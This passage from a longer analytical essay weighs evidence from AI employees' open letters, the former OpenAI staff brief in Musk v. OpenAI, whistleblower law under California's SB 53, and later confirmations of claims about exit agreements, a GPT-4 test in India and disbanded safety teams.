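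Meta's low share does not show that its staff felt safer, because the most fearful employees may not have signed at all, even anonymously. Meta also had only 11 anonymous signers, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentage noticeably.

Timing also weakens the argument. Employees who signed before publication may not have known that their company would endorse the text, and thezvi described it as "now endorsed" by both companies only the day after. An endorsement also doesn't bind a company for long. The three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had all signed by name. They did not blame the petition, but a cautious colleague might have been glad to have signed anonymously.

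The letters also drew on different companies. Almost 400 of the first 450 signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* worked at Google, according to Engadget, and Google's staff were the most likely to sign *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously. Comparing the first letter's 50% anonymous share with the 35% among Google's signers of the second gives a gap of 15 percentage points, down from 26 for the two letters as a whole. The 15-point gap is still rough, because Engadget's "roughly 50 percent" covered both companies whose staff signed the first letter. Both percentages could also have changed later, because the lists kept growing and late signers may have been more or less cautious than early ones. The design of the form may also matter, since a prominent "sign anonymously" box would tempt people who would otherwise have given their names without much thought.

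An anonymous signature is very weak evidence of fear when the employer likes the letter. It is stronger evidence when the letter criticises the employer, though perhaps a quarter or a third of the signers would have withheld their names anyway.

### How anonymous reports fare at company hotlines

Open letters rarely lead to an investigation with a recorded result, but complaints to company hotlines do. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells the systems that many companies use to collect such reports. At the median organisation, investigators found 50% of named reports wholly or partly correct, compared with about 34% of anonymous ones, and the gap had barely changed in three years.

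The odds are 1 to 1 for a named report and about 1 to 2 for an anonymous one. A name would roughly double the odds that a complaint was correct if named and anonymous reporters were otherwise equally likely to be right, but the two groups complain about different things.

| Subject of report | Anonymous | Found wholly or partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
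| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of assets | 21% | 74% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

A data breach leaves records, while a complaint about discrimination often turns on what a manager was thinking. People tend to give their names for the kind of report that is easier to prove. The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that anonymity makes no difference within any of NAVEX's 24 subjects. Weighting each subject by its share of reports, investigators would then confirm about 54% of named reports and 49% of anonymous ones. So the choice of subject explains roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap. (The estimate pools all reports, whereas the published gap compares medians across organisations, so it is only approximate.)

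Some of the remaining gap probably reflects how hard it is to check a report without questioning the person who made it. NAVEX's systems let anonymous reporters return to answer questions, but at the median organisation they did so for only 31% of anonymous reports. Investigators confirmed 60% of the reports that arrived outside the hotline and website. Most of those reports were made in person, and almost none were anonymous. But anonymity is evidently not the only thing that affects whether a report is confirmed, because investigators confirmed more web reports than telephone reports, 39% against 33%, even though people were much more likely to report anonymously online.

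The figures may also make anonymous reports look more reliable than they are. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and vague complaints from people they can't reach are likely to be closed for that reason. The employer also usually runs or pays for the investigation, so "unsubstantiated" can mean that the company did not look very hard. The 16% substantiation rate for retaliation reports, most of which came from people who gave their names, could reflect weak complaints or reluctant investigators.

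*Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) describes an experiment in which 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit assessed reports of wrongdoing in financial reporting. The researchers varied whether the source was anonymous and whether the wrongdoers had got around the company's controls or exploited serious weaknesses in them, which would reflect badly on the auditors. The auditors rated anonymous reports as significantly less credible. They also found reports that exposed weak controls less credible, but assigned more resources to investigating them.

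That experiment measured what auditors believe, so it cannot show whether they were right to doubt anonymous sources. The result about weak controls gives some reason to question their doubts, since they were more sceptical of claims that would embarrass them. An AI company's managers might likewise find it convenient to dismiss an anonymous complaint about their own tests. Still, the auditors were sensible to be willing to spend money on reports they doubted, because a claim that is probably false can be worth investigating if a great deal depends on it.

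An earlier experiment by James Hunton and Jacob Rose, on how board members handle anonymous reports, can no longer be used as evidence. The journal retracted it in 2015 because Hunton, who had generated the data, did not provide evidence to support them, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). His university had found that he fabricated data in two other studies. Rose, who also worked on the 2012 study, asked for the retraction himself. Hunton published under his own name and title, but this did not make the data any easier to confirm.

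The hotline figures suggest that readers should roughly halve the odds they give an allegation if it is anonymous and they know nothing else about it. That discount does not automatically apply to Right to Warn, because its anonymous signers endorsed the same words as its named ones and made no separate allegation that an investigator could confirm or reject.

### When detail can replace a name

American courts have had to decide when an anonymous tip gives police "reasonable suspicion", which is enough to stop a person briefly and investigate but far too little to convict. Three Supreme Court decisions distinguish the kinds of detail that make an anonymous source more believable from those that do not.

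In Alabama v. White (1990), an anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a particular apartment at a particular time, get into a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight and drive to Dobey's Motel carrying cocaine. Officers watched White leave and take the most direct route towards the motel, then stopped the car and found marijuana. The Court called it a close case but upheld the stop. It reasoned that a stranger would not normally know where White was about to go, and that someone with such inside knowledge was more likely to know about the drugs too.

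In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. Anyone walking past could have described the shirt, so the accurate description gave the officers no reason to believe the caller about a concealed weapon. The caller being right did not make the search lawful, because the officers had no good reason to believe the tip beforehand.

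Navarette v. California (2014) split the Court five to four. A 911 caller reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its model, number plate and location. Police found the truck and followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, but stopped it. The majority considered the tip reliable because the caller was describing something that had just happened to her, and because the 911 system records and can trace calls, which discourages lying. Justice Scalia, dissenting, objected that confirming the truck's location did not confirm that its driver was drunk.

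An anonymous AI employee who correctly named a model and its launch date would be in the position of the caller in J.L., because everyone knows those things. Suppose instead that the employee wrote, before the launch, that managors had cut a ten-day safety review to four days and would announce the model the following Tuesday. If the announcement came on Tuesday, readers would have good reason to think the writer had inside knowledge. They would have less reason to believe the claim about the review, because a resentful employee can know the launch schedule and still invent what happened in the review. Justice Stevens made a similar objection in White, that anyone with a grudge who knew the suspect's routine could have made the same call.

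The most useful details are therefore in the allegation itself, such as the date of the meeting where managers shortened the review, or the title of the document that recorded their decision. Journalists, courts and regulators can try to verify these details without knowing who supplied them. Right to Warn includes no such details from any signer, so nothing in the text makes up for the six missing names.

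Navarette also shows a drawback of deleting signers' data. The majority considered the caller somewhat more credible because police could have traced her if she had lied. Once the organisers of We Will Not Be Divided delete their records, nobody can trace an anonymous signer who lied to them. Deletion is still reasonable when it protects people who only want to express a view. For an accusation of misconduct, a lawyer or journalist who still knows the source's identity provides a better check.

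### Protection for employees who give their names

An employee deciding whether to be named in 2026 has more legal protection than the signers of Right to Warn had. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections including transparency requirements*. The main change, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, is that employees can now report many more safety problems to the authorities. They may report a developer they believe has concealed a critical safety incident. They may also report a large developer that is breaking its own published safety framework or has made materially false statements about it. Protecting reports of broken safety frameworks partly answers the complaint in Right to Warn that whistleblower law covered only illegal acts.

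Protection for warnings about catastrophic risk is narrower and explicitly covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained that these employees need "reasonable cause" to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The threshold for a catastrophe is 50 endangered lives or $1 billion in damage, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. An engineer who thinks only that a test was sloppy may well not meet that threshold.

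Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees may use if they believe "in good faith" that such a danger exists. Digital Watch reported Lessig's view that a good-faith standard for reporting would simplify the protections, but the law applies that standard only to these internal channels. An employee who is honestly worried but unsure whether the evidence is strong enough therefore has clearer permission to complain anonymously inside the company than to go to the state.

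A report to the state also needs officials who can assess it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argued that officials must be able to understand and test a claim that a model has escaped its developer's control, and noted that California's attorney general was hiring an AI expert. It suggested that without such expertise, American employees might report to a European channel instead. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law but welcomed its requirement that companies post notices of employees' rights.

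SB 53's protections should not much change how a reader interprets an anonymous open letter, because they cover reports to authorities and within the company, and signing a public letter is neither. This applies to the anonymous signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* and *Pacing the Frontier*, which both appeared after the law took effect. Even a covered employee gets a legal claim after a company retaliates, which may be little comfort to someone who has lost a visa along with a job. The law also does not obviously address the subtler pressures that Barnes described.

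If a member of a safety team says only in an anonymous public post that a company broke its published framework, readers can now reasonably ask whether that person also told the attorney general, though the answer will usually be confidential. If the new channels work, the best-informed complaints will increasingly be confidential too, and open letters could become rarer even if companies don't improve how they test their models.

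## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's court case, and all of them gave their names. They wanted to stop the company from ending its nonprofit's control over the business. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and since 2019 it had raised money from investors through a for-profit subsidiary that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it announced that a public benefit corporation would take over its operations. Directors of these corporations must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but no longer control it.

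The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. Lawrence Lessig represented them, with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh as local counsel. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims before trial, and the twelve offered their brief in support of Musk's reply. They attached a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

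### What the signers saw and what they argued

The brief combines the signers' memories of working at OpenAI with predictions and legal argument. The table sorts the main claims reported by NBC San Diego, Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

| Claim | Kind | How the signers could know |
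|---|---|---|
| Executives repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was important to the mission | Heard at work | They were present |
| The nonprofit's mission helped OpenAI to recruit, especially among people worried about AI safety | Seen at work | Their own decisions and those of colleagues |
| Some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight | Seen at work | First-hand only for those who did so |
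| Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit was in control and that profits were capped | Public record | Anyone can read the testimony |
| Shareholders in control would want to race competitors and might cut corners on safety | Inference about motives | Reasoning from incentives |
| OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it | Legal argument and prediction | Reading the Charter and the restructuring plan |
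| Ending nonprofit control would violate the mission and breach the trust of staff and donors | Legal and moral argument | No special access needed |

The brief's claim about what executives told staff is strong evidence that they said it, because several signers could have heard such remarks separately and OpenAI had said much the same in public. When OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stake. That announcement appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that some of the twelve signed later in April. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety leader who was not among the twelve, also objected to the restructuring, writing that it was not what he had signed up for.

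The claims about recruitment are a little weaker. People who turned down an offer from Google know that they did, but may be less reliable about why. Salary, colleagues and the chance to work on the best models probably mattered too, and someone who has fallen out with an employer may remember the mission as mattering more than it did.

Very little of this concerns safety practice. The signers came closest when they warned that a company run for shareholders might "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety", but that was a prediction about a structure that did not yet exist. None of the claims reported by the three outlets describes a shortened test, a missed review or a safety team that lacked computing power. If the brief had clearly alleged anything of that kind, reporters would probably have led with it. Goldman instead led with Markov's attack on Altman's integrity.

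The brief should barely change a reader's estimate of how well OpenAI tested its models, because people who joined a company because a charity controlled it would object to losing that control even if every test had been excellent. Nonprofit control did matter to safety, since it determined who could overrule investors in an emergency. Altman wrote in an October 2022 text message that the structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". But a board might never use that power, and a company that lost it could still test its models carefully.

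### Markov's declaration

Markov's three pages contain more specific claims than the rest of the filing, and he made them under penalty of perjury. His argument, as Goldman, The Decoder and Futurism reported it, has six steps:

1. OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity.
2. At a company-wide meeting in 2024, Altman denied having known about this.
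3. Leaked documents then showed that Altman had signed off on the terms.
4. Altman had therefore lied to employees.
5. He was very likely lying to them about other important subjects too, including the company's commitment to its Charter.
6. The Charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff but did nothing to restrain the company's growth.

Many colleagues heard Altman speak at the meeting and could easily have contradicted a false account. The former employee relied on the news site Vox for the leaked documents, but other people could read them too.

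Altman's signature makes his denial harder to believe, though executives sometimes sign papers they have not read or do not remember. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about him, according to Goldman, but companies often decline to discuss pending litigation.

Even a proven lie about exit agreements would be only moderate evidence about the Charter. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that OpenAI's leaders never meant the Charter to restrain them. Suppose also that leaders like that would lie about an embarrassing agreement 60% of the time, and that leaders who took the Charter seriously would do so 30% of the time. The lie would have a ratio of 2 and would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 46%. If the reader were only 70% sure that Altman had lied, the estimate would rise to about 38%. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

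Markov went further, writing that the restructuring plan had helped convince him that OpenAI had used the Charter "all along as a facade". But a company that sincerely adopted the Charter in 2018 and found it too expensive by 2024 could have announced the same plan. To tell which happened, a reader would need records of decisions in which following the Charter would have cost OpenAI money. Markov said the company presented the Charter to staff as the foundation for all its strategic decisions, which suggests looking at records of those decisions.

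The inference from how OpenAI treats its Charter to how it tests its products is even weaker. A company might value its charter mainly as a recruiting tool and still test its products thoroughly, because a dangerous product could ruin the company.

### His savings, his employer and OpenAI's reply

Because of his OpenAI shares, Markov told Goldman, he had more to lose than to gain from the filing. A large possible loss is not the same as a large expected one, however. Suppose he had owned $1 million of OpenAI shares, that they would have fallen by 40% if Musk had won, and that the filing raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point. Then:

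expected loss = $1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.01 = $4,000

Markov's job at Anthropic, however, gave him an interest in Musk winning. Investors had made part of OpenAI's funding conditional on the restructuring, so a Musk victory could have weakened one of Anthropic's main competitors. If Markov had also owned $1 million of Anthropic shares, and a Musk victory would have raised their value by 10%, the filing's expected benefit to him through those shares would have been $1,000. With $4 million of Anthropic shares, his expected gain would have cancelled out the expected loss on his OpenAI holding. Goldman did not report the size of that holding or whether Markov had any Anthropic shares.

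His disclosure is good evidence that he was not trying to profit from his OpenAI shares. It is weaker evidence against other motives, such as anger at Altman or a wish to justify his move to a company founded by people who had left OpenAI over similar concerns. Those motives matter much more for his conclusions about Altman's character and the Charter than for his account of what Altman told a room full of employees.

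OpenAI pointed out where some of the signers now worked, without directly accusing them of bias. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same structure as Musk's xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The spokesperson also said that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same.

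That is a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but a weak answer to the brief. The signers had said that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also misses their main complaint, which was that a charity was giving up commitments it had already made. *Not for Private Gain* pointed out that OpenAI's competitors were not nonprofits with a duty to the public. An employee can consistently work for a public benefit corporation and object when a charity hands its business to one.

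### Why the judge refused the brief

In a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (1 May 2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused permission to file the brief, writing that it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve.

Her reason depended on the type of motion. A defendant who moves to dismiss a claim argues that it would fail even if everything the plaintiff alleged were true, as Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explained. The judge therefore assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law offers a remedy for them, so extra evidence for them doesn't help at that stage. Volokh made the same point in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), adding that any decision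 on breach of contract or fraud was still to come.

The rest of the order confirms that the judge was not rejecting the signers' account. She let Musk pursue his claim that OpenAI's founders had fraudulently promised to keep it a nonprofit, along with claims for breach of implied contract and charitable trust. She would have had to accept Musk's own allegations as true even if she had thought the brief false. In the same footnote, she denied OpenAI's request to take notice of documents from an earlier lawsuit because they did not help her either.

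The judge would have had the same reason to refuse the brief whether its factual claims were accurate or invented, so the refusal is almost no evidence for or against any of them. Neither the refusal nor the survival of Musk's fraud claim is a finding for or against the signers.

The brief also had a relevance problem, because Musk's case depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised him and whether he had relied on it. He resigned from OpenAI in February 2018, and none of the twelve had worked there when he and Altman exchanged emails about the new nonprofit in 2015. An engineer who turned down Google because of the Charter can attest to their own reliance on it, not Musk's. A commenter on Katzke's *AI Safety Newsletter* thought it very damaging to OpenAI that its former staff described the Charter as binding, but wondered whether the Charter had come early enough to affect Musk.

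### The Encode brief

Gonzalez Rogers had accepted an earlier brief on the same side from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) records that OpenAI and Microsoft had declined to consent to it, so their opposition was evidently not enough to keep a brief out.

Encode filed its brief in December 2024, when Musk was asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked the restructuring until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Encode addressed the last requirement, arguing that the public had an interest in keeping advanced AI under a charity with a legal duty to put safety first. It pointed out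 that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no such duty to the public under Delaware law.

Encode also made factual claims. It cited a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and it quoted OpenAI's tax filing, Charter and website. The judge could look all of these up without having to trust Encode, unlike an account of what an executive had said at a staff meeting in 2021.

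The two briefs overlapped a good deal. Both relied on OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to assist it instead. But the judge had refused the injunction five weeks before the former employees filed, and she no longer had to decide the question of the public interest.

The judge accepted Encode's brief without necessarily agreeing with it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called Musk's chance of proving that a contract or charitable trust existed "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. She accepted that an injunction would be in the public interest if there was a trust and OpenAI was about to breach it, and she offered Musk an early trial.

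### Personal knowledge and cross-examination

When a court does need facts, it looks for witnesses who perceived them. Witnesses can show personal knowledge through their own testimony, for example by explaining that they attended a meeting. The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from proving that something happened by repeating what someone else said about it. It treats an opposing party's statements differently, so in a lawsuit against a company, an employee can usually testify to what its chief executive told staff.

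The injunction order shows how these rules apply to second-hand accounts. Musk's company xAI claimed that OpenAI had forbidden its investors to fund competitors, and offered articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers called newspaper articles "classic hearsay" and gave them little weight, although a judge may consider hearsay at that stage. xAI later added sworn declarations. In one, its chief financial officer repeated what two investors had told him. Others described the ban as "common knowledge" among investors. The judge disregarded the declarations because xAI had submitted them too late, and said they would not have changed the result anyway. She noted that xAI had been unable to produce a single declaration from an investor.

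Those declarations were sworn, but a sworn statement can still repeat a rumour, including one about safety practice. If a former policy researcher swears that it was common knowledge that OpenAI rushed its tests, the researcher may be sincere and still have heard this only from one frustrated colleague.

Cross-examination lets the other side look for such weaknesses. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked a signer which executive had praised nonprofit control, at which meeting and in what words. They could have asked a recruit how much OpenAI had offered to pay, and whether any email from that time mentioned the Charter. Suppose such questioning discredits half of all mistaken accounts and a tenth of accurate ones, since honest witnesses sometimes get flustered. Then 90% of accurate accounts and 50% of mistaken ones would withstand it, so withstanding it would multiply the odds that an account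 is true by 1.8.

The brief never went through that process. Press reports mention no sworn statements from eleven of its twelve signers, and a lawyer had to combine the signers' recollections into a text they could all accept. When a group writes that "some" members turned down competitors, readers cannot tell which members did or how many of the others are repeating what they heard. Markov's declaration avoids most of these problems because one named person swore to it and described a meeting he could be asked about. But it also remained untested, and it was no more useful than the brief on a motion to dismiss.

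Twelve separate declarations, each limited to what the signer had seen, would have been better evidence for a later stage of the case. Musk could also call the signers as witnesses, and one of them, Rosie Campbell, testified at the 2026 trial, by which time the facts were what mattered. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

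Readers can usefully ask of each sentence in a group statement which signer witnessed the event it describes and whether anyone has had a chance to question that signer. They need not apply a court's rules to every public statement, because courts exclude some useful information that a jury might give too much weight, and courts can order witnesses to attend, which readers cannot.

### The letter to two attorneys general

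Less than two weeks after the brief, a wider group sent *Not for Private Gain* to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike the judge, the attorneys general had the power to investigate OpenAI and enforce its duties as a charity. The signers asked them to demand answers about the restructuring and to keep the nonprofit in control. Fortune reported that the signers also sent the letter to the nonprofit's board.

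Ten of the letter's 35 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and five of them had also signed the brief: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Lessig signed the letter, as did Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had filed Encode's brief. The three documents therefore came partly from the same people, so their agreement on the legal argument is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

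The letter contains more about safety practice than the reported parts of the brief. Its signers wrote that OpenAI's testing had reportedly become less thorough, that the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, and that it had broken its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to a safety team. These claims are serious and fairly specific, but the signers presented them with footnotes, as part of OpenAI's "recent track record", and did not say that any of the ten former employees had witnessed the events. All ten had left by the end of 2024, so none could have observed tests in 2025 as an employee. On these points, the letter should add little to a reader's confidence beyond what its sources justify.

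Most of the letter uses public documents to compare OpenAI's existing structure with the planned one. It lists six safeguards and marks a safeguard's future as "unknown" where OpenAI had not said what would happen to it. The letter predicts that the plan would end the nonprofit's legal priority over profit, and reports rumours that the plan would remove the caps on investors' returns.

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to the two attorneys general. In October it completed a revised restructuring that removed the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors of the new public benefit corporation and received about 26% of its shares. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that the corporation's directors would consider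 only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a committee of the nonprofit's board could stop a model's release.

The signers of the letter and the brief got much, but not all, of what they most wanted. Officials who supervise charities had legal reasons to protect nonprofit control however good OpenAI's tests were, so the signers' success is not evidence that OpenAI had rushed those tests. The new agreement gives the public something more definite to check than the Charter did, namely whether a committee with the power to halt a release uses it.

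### Competitors' employees defend Anthropic

In March 2026, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, within hours of the company suing over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The Department of War had applied the label after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted lawful military use of its models. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the employees. They signed in a personal capacity, as *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) also noted.

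The brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic consisted largely of professional opinion, at least in the passages reporters quoted. The signers called the government's decision "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026), and predicted harm to American competitiveness in AI. Such opinions suit an amicus brief better than disputed memories, because a judge can weigh the reasoning without deciding whether a witness is telling the truth. Senior researchers can say with some authority how their colleagues would react to a government blacklist, but they have less expertise in judging whether an official exceeded a legal power.

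The signers' sincerity is easier to believe because they were helping a competitor. OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, and both companies stood to gain customers if the government shut Anthropic out. Markov's criticism of OpenAI, by contrast, helped his new employer's position. Still, the researchers may have feared that the government would treat their own companies the same way next, which would give them a self-interested reason to sign.

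Their brief provides almost no evidence about how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic tests its models. Nolan's article contains a more useful clue about decisions inside OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Kalinowski gave no dates or documents, and a hardware leader may not have seen every discussion. But the complaint concerns how OpenAI reached a decision, and colleagues who were present could confirm or dispute it.

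## Which claims were later confirmed, and how

Colleagues, documents or the company itself can sometimes show whether a complaint like Kalinowski's is true. They have at least partly confirmed four claims about OpenAI: that its exit agreements silenced former staff, that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before a required safety review, that OpenAI closed two teams working on long-term risks, and that it rushed the testing of GPT-4o.

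### The exit agreements

Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in mid-May 2024, and CNBC reported on 23 May that the company had sent a memo releasing former staff from them. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, cited both reports in a letter to Sam Altman that August. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June, twelve days after the CNBC report.

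Anyone who had followed the news therefore learned almost nothing about the agreements from the letter. The signers could vouch for what they had been asked to sign, but by June nobody disputed it. A reader who was already 99% sure that the agreements existed would have become only 99.9% sure, even after a statement with a likelihood ratio of 10.

Two statements by OpenAI each confirmed that the provisions had existed. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had "voided" them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The company's promise to senators was slightly narrower because it allowed for exceptions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why it wrote the provisions.

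In a July complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. OpenAI could drop its ban on criticism without conceding either allegation, and it replied that its policy protected staff who went to any government agency. For better evidence, Grassley asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and requested the records of each case.

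### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft had acknowledged testing a chatbot in India well before Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to the New York Times. In 2023 a spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. That statement could accurately describe how the tests began but omit what Microsoft was testing by 2022.

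The model in Kokotajlo's June 2024 allegation was GPT-4, which Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates this reversal to April 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker. But Warren and Trahan described the reversal in August 2024, so it must have happened within about two months of Kokotajlo's allegation.

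A company has little reason to confess to a release that never happened. Suppose a reader gave the allegation a 50% chance of being true before Microsoft answered. Suppose also that companies deny 90% of false allegations and 50% of true ones. The denial should then have lowered the reader's estimate to 36%. If companies later withdraw 10% of their false denials but only 0.5% of their accurate ones, the reversal has a ratio of 20 and raises the estimate to 92%. (A reader who had treated the denial as the end of the matter would have been wrong for two months.)

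Later accounts mostly added detail. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's report that an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, who signed both the 2024 letter and the 2025 brief, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored". Windows Central summarised a Wall Street Journal report that also described a release without the joint board's approval. These reports may well rest on the same few insiders, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

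The incident is better evidence about Microsoft's conduct than about OpenAI's. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's review process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's account if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the worldwide launch.

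Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve signers of the 2025 brief, testified about the release in May 2026. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft had conceded the facts long before, so her testimony did little to confirm them. Her statement about the risk is more informative, because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and a dangerous model would have helped their case.

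One missed review is weaker evidence about a company's general practice when the company has had many releases to review. If careless companies skip the review for 20% of releases and careful ones for 2%, then over ten releases 89% of careless companies and 18% of careful ones would skip at least one, a ratio of 4.9. Over fifty releases, nearly all careless companies and 64% of careful ones would, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every occasion on which a product had bypassed its safety protocols. That list, together with the total number of releases, would be far more useful than another account of what happened in India.

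### Two closed teams

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. By July the company had redistributed the team's work, according to a Washington Post story that Sun Journal republished. According to the Mendocino Voice, Campbell testified that managers told her at the end of 2024 that they were closing her team, AGI Readiness, and would also disband Superalignment. That date must be too late for Superalignment, but it is unclear whether Campbell or the reporter made the mistake.

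Both teams did close, but a company can close a team and keep doing its work. Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of it. A separate preparedness team tested models before release, so closing AGI Readiness may not have reduced testing. OpenAI offered the AGI Readiness staff other jobs, but Campbell said that about half of them left the company and that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. Her account is good evidence that OpenAI lost specialists in long-term risk. How much safety work it lost also depends on what those who stayed did next.

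The evidence about computing power is more direct. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's total. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Leike reportedly complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

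Those percentages may be shares of different totals. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it promised the team 20 of them. If its total then grew to 300, 1% to 2% would be 3 to 6 units, still far short of 20. The total would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold for 1% to 2% of it to equal 20 units.

OpenAI also later described the promise differently. In July 2024, Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. According to NDTV, the company's reassurance to them applied the 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years". Under that description, other teams' work would count, and OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving Superalignment very little computing power in the team's first year.

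The four sources are probably right that the team received much less than its members had expected. Leike's complaint, if the magazine reported it accurately, came from a named manager who knew what he had requested. But the 1% to 2% is an estimate from unnamed people who may have learned it from one another, and OpenAI has published no figures to check it against.

### One week for GPT-4o

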